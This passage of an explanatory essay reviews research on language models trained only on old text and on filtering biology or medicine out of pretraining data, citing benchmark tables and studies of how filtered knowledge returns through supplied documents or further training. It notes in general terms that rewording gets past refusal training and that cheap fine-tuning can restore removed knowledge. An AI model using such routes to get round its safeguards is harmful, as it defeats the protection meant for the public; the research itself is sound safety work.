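`((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a")`

Here `ord` turns a letter into a number, and `% 26` takes the remainder after dividing by 26, so that the alphabet starts again after *z*. If *a* counts as 0, then *x* is 23. Adding 5 gives 28, which leaves a remainder of 2, the number for *c*. The model copied the whole function and changed the first plus sign to a minus sign. Decoding *c* then gives 2 − 5 = −3, which in Python leaves a remainder of 23, the number for *x*.

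Levine and colleagues say that this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is plausible, because the line contains two plus signs and the model changed the right one. It would have learned from arithmetic books from before 1931 that subtraction reverses addition, so it only had to apply this in an unfamiliar notation. But one success in up to 100 attempts is weak evidence, since a model that usually copies the function unchanged could sometimes make this edit by luck. The edit also worked partly by luck, because some programming languages, including C, give −3 as the remainder, and in those it would have decoded the first five letters of the alphabet wrongly. Nothing in the encoding function shows which convention Python follows.

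### Why talkie's low score is hard to interpret

The Python test doesn't establish an upper limit, partly because the prompts contained examples but no explanation of the language. The coding agents that learned Brainfuck had its full specification and could run their programs. A beginner's manual written for a reader in 1930 might help talkie more than a handful of random functions.

Talkie also differs from its twin in much more than knowledge of computers. It did worse on standard tests, and removing the questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from errors in machine-read scans and from the mix of subjects in old books. In a controlled experiment, a model trained on ordinary scans of old texts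 learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of them. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared talkie with other models in *A Language Model from 1913*, as part of testing their own model, TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913. ARC is a set of school science questions with an easy and a hard version.

| Model | End of training text | Weights | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
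|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

On these tests, talkie is only slightly better than a 2019 model about an eighth of its size. Some of the science questions depend on later discoveries, but HellaSwag mostly tests common sense about everyday situations. Talkie therefore seems to lack general competence as well as knowledge of computers, and models as weak as GPT-2 learn little from examples, whatever the subject. Stronger models trained on old text would make a much fairer test. In April 2026 talkie's makers were training a successor at the level of GPT-3, and they estimated that enough old text exists for one at the level of the original ChatGPT.

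Researchers could also use a capable model of this kind to test how much can be worked out from what was already known. Levine and colleagues suggest checking whether such models can arrive at inventions made after their training text ends, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. They also cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

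### Later text that slipped through

The model talkie learned some facts from after its intended cutoff, although Levine and colleagues describe models trained on old text as "contamination-free by construction". When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his New Deal laws, but incorrectly gave 1937 as the year he left office. It also gave some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

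Some of this probably came from misdated modern documents, or from old books with later introductions and footnotes. The makers had trained software to detect and remove documents containing anachronisms, but it missed some. The chat version was also influenced by Anthropic's Claude models, which are modern and which judged its answers and took part in its practice conversations.

Luo and colleagues found more sources of later text, including library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses added when books were scanned. They removed as much of this as they could. They also built their own list of tokens from the old texts, because a modern list would contain modern words. They say removing every trace from scanned collections is still difficult.

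A model can still lack knowledge of the modern world despite a few leaks. To measure how much is missing, Luo and colleagues calculated how many bits per byte each model needed to predict descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, which applies the information definition of knowledge to a whole period of history. Models trained on old text predicted descriptions of events after their cutoff less well, while a modern Llama model predicted descriptions of old and recent events about equally well.

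Leaked political history is also weak evidence that Python leaked, since the introduction to a reprinted novel is unlikely to contain Python code. A test without Python examples in the prompt would help settle whether Python leaked, but Levine and colleagues report scores only with examples.

### Removing one branch of biology

Removing one subject from the training text makes a cleaner comparison than removing a century. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about parts of biology that someone could misuse, to test whether this knowledge could be kept out of a model after its weights were published. They trained several models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text.

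The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist words. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those it classified as harmless, which reduced the share removed from that stage to about 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

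The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, including HellaSwag and the parts of MMLU unrelated to biology. The researchers caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with factual questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they presented each answer separately so that a model couldn't compare it with the others, and the filtered models scored at the level of chance.

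They then made a new test to see whether the models could answer questions with the relevant text in the prompt. Another language model read 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and wrote a question about each. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer without the abstract and that a non-expert would find hard without it but trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered and unfiltered models both did well. For these questions, a passage containing the answer largely made up for the missing training data.

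This is a good test of whether the filtered models could understand text about the subject, but it gives little evidence of whether they could work in it. The models didn't have to find the right abstract, and because the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, they required almost no expert judgment. A harder test would put a textbook in the prompt, ask for something the textbook doesn't state, and compare the filtered and unfiltered models. The CL-bench results suggest that both might do badly.

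The researchers also combined filtering with *circuit breaking*, further training that disrupts a model's internal states when a text concerns the unwanted subject. These models did much worse on the same questions, even with the answer in the prompt. A model's weights can therefore prevent it from using supplied material, but in this experiment ignorance of the subject did not do so without deliberate interference.

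Filtering removes some kinds of behaviour better than others. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than ordinary ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model can be abusive without any precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts come from a small share of its training documents. If they are right, filtering works best on knowledge that the model can't infer from the rest of its training data. Such knowledge includes many of the facts that are easiest to supply in a document.

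### How the effect changes with size

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering a subject out of the training data became more effective as models grew, even though a larger model might be expected to learn more from the few traces a filter misses. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

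They compared two methods. Document filtering leaves out any document that a classifier labels as medical. Token filtering keeps the document and removes only the medical words and phrases. An article about hydroponic vegetables, for instance, might lose a clause about food poisoning. This added precision matters because a model can learn from short passages. GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, learned some basic French from quotations in English documents. In the more effective version of token filtering, a placeholder replaced each medical token, and the model was not trained to predict the placeholder.

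Rathi and Radford measured how well each filtered model predicted medical text, then estimated how much training computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. Matching the largest token-filtered model would take less than 1/7,000 of the computation used to train it, and matching the largest document-filtered model would take about 1/30. The differences were smaller for smaller models, mainly because unfiltered models get better at medicine as they grow, while filtered ones improve much less.

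In models trained this way, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of weights. With document filtering, the 1.8-billion-weight model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 330 million weights, and with token filtering, about as well as one with 21 million. No model in the main comparison was that small, so the factor of 7,000 apparently depends on extending a trend line beyond the measured range. The factor also exaggerates the loss of useful knowledge, because token filtering directly prevents the model from learning to write medical words.

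Other tests confirm the loss. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical examination questions, but their scores did not fall noticeably in subjects outside biology and medicine. After token filtering, models answered common health questions correctly at least ten times less often, and in one case gave the answer that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

A simple probe of the filtered models' internal states distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as in an ordinary model, but it was worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model like this might detect that it should look something up but have difficulty choosing the right search terms, although nobody has tested this directly.

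These results measure what the models know without help. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently large model might learn a removed subject from a few examples found with a search tool. Larger models are generally better at using supplied material, so as models grew, filtering could make a bigger difference to performance without such material, A(W, ∅, b), but a smaller difference to performance with it, A(W, S, b). The models tested have at most 1.8 billion weights, which is too few to show whether this would happen.

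Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found a similar trend in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data that either included or excluded viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins, especially the larger models, but hardly affected their performance on other proteins.

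This study also gives a rough measure of how far general competence carries over to a missing subject. On one prediction task, the correlation between the model's ranking and experimental results rose from the smallest model to the largest as follows.

| Proteins tested | Trained on all proteins | Trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Other | +0.232 | +0.231 |

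On viral proteins, the filtered models improved 36% as much with growth as the unfiltered ones, though the uncertainty is large (13–60%). Some of this gain may come from non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, which this version of the filter left in. The experiment can't show whether a document would have supplied the rest of the gain, because these models read only protein sequences, not text.

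### What filtering achieves

The case for filtering is strongest when a model has to work without outside information. A filtered model with no search tool doesn't know the subject. Rewording a request won't get the knowledge out of it, as it might with a model trained to refuse, which still has the knowledge in its weights.

Filtering can also help when documents are available, because someone still has to find the right ones. A company that runs the model on its own computers can control what it reads, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a specialist database while withholding it from everyone else. The filtered model's ability to learn from documents would then be useful to doctors and biologists, who have legitimate reasons to ask about subjects that others might misuse. Rathi and Radford add that a model without stored knowledge would have to do more of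 its reasoning in writing, which would give monitoring software more to examine.

A person who has the weights can try to teach the model the missing subject through further training. Filtering makes this harder than most other safeguards do, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing time for a model like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. The person would also need the skill and suitable data, and O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the more serious obstacle. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed the subject throughout the original training. A model with about a billion weights then needed over 20 times as many training tokens to regain medicine as it did after filtering alone. That result is for changing the weights, so we can't infer from it how many tokens a user would need to supply in the prompt.

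Filtering puts no firm limit on a system that can search. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions about the removed subject when given a relevant passage, so a closed-book test is a poor guide to what such a model can do with retrieval.

O'Brien and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that if the information is easy to find, a person could search for it without the model, so the model adds little. This is convincing when the person only wants to look up a fact, but less so when they have a hundred documents that they can't understand or combine, because a model with good general competence might interpret and combine them. How much the model would help depends on how well it can apply unfamiliar technical material, which the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* did not measure. Newer models may do this much better than the small ones in these studies.
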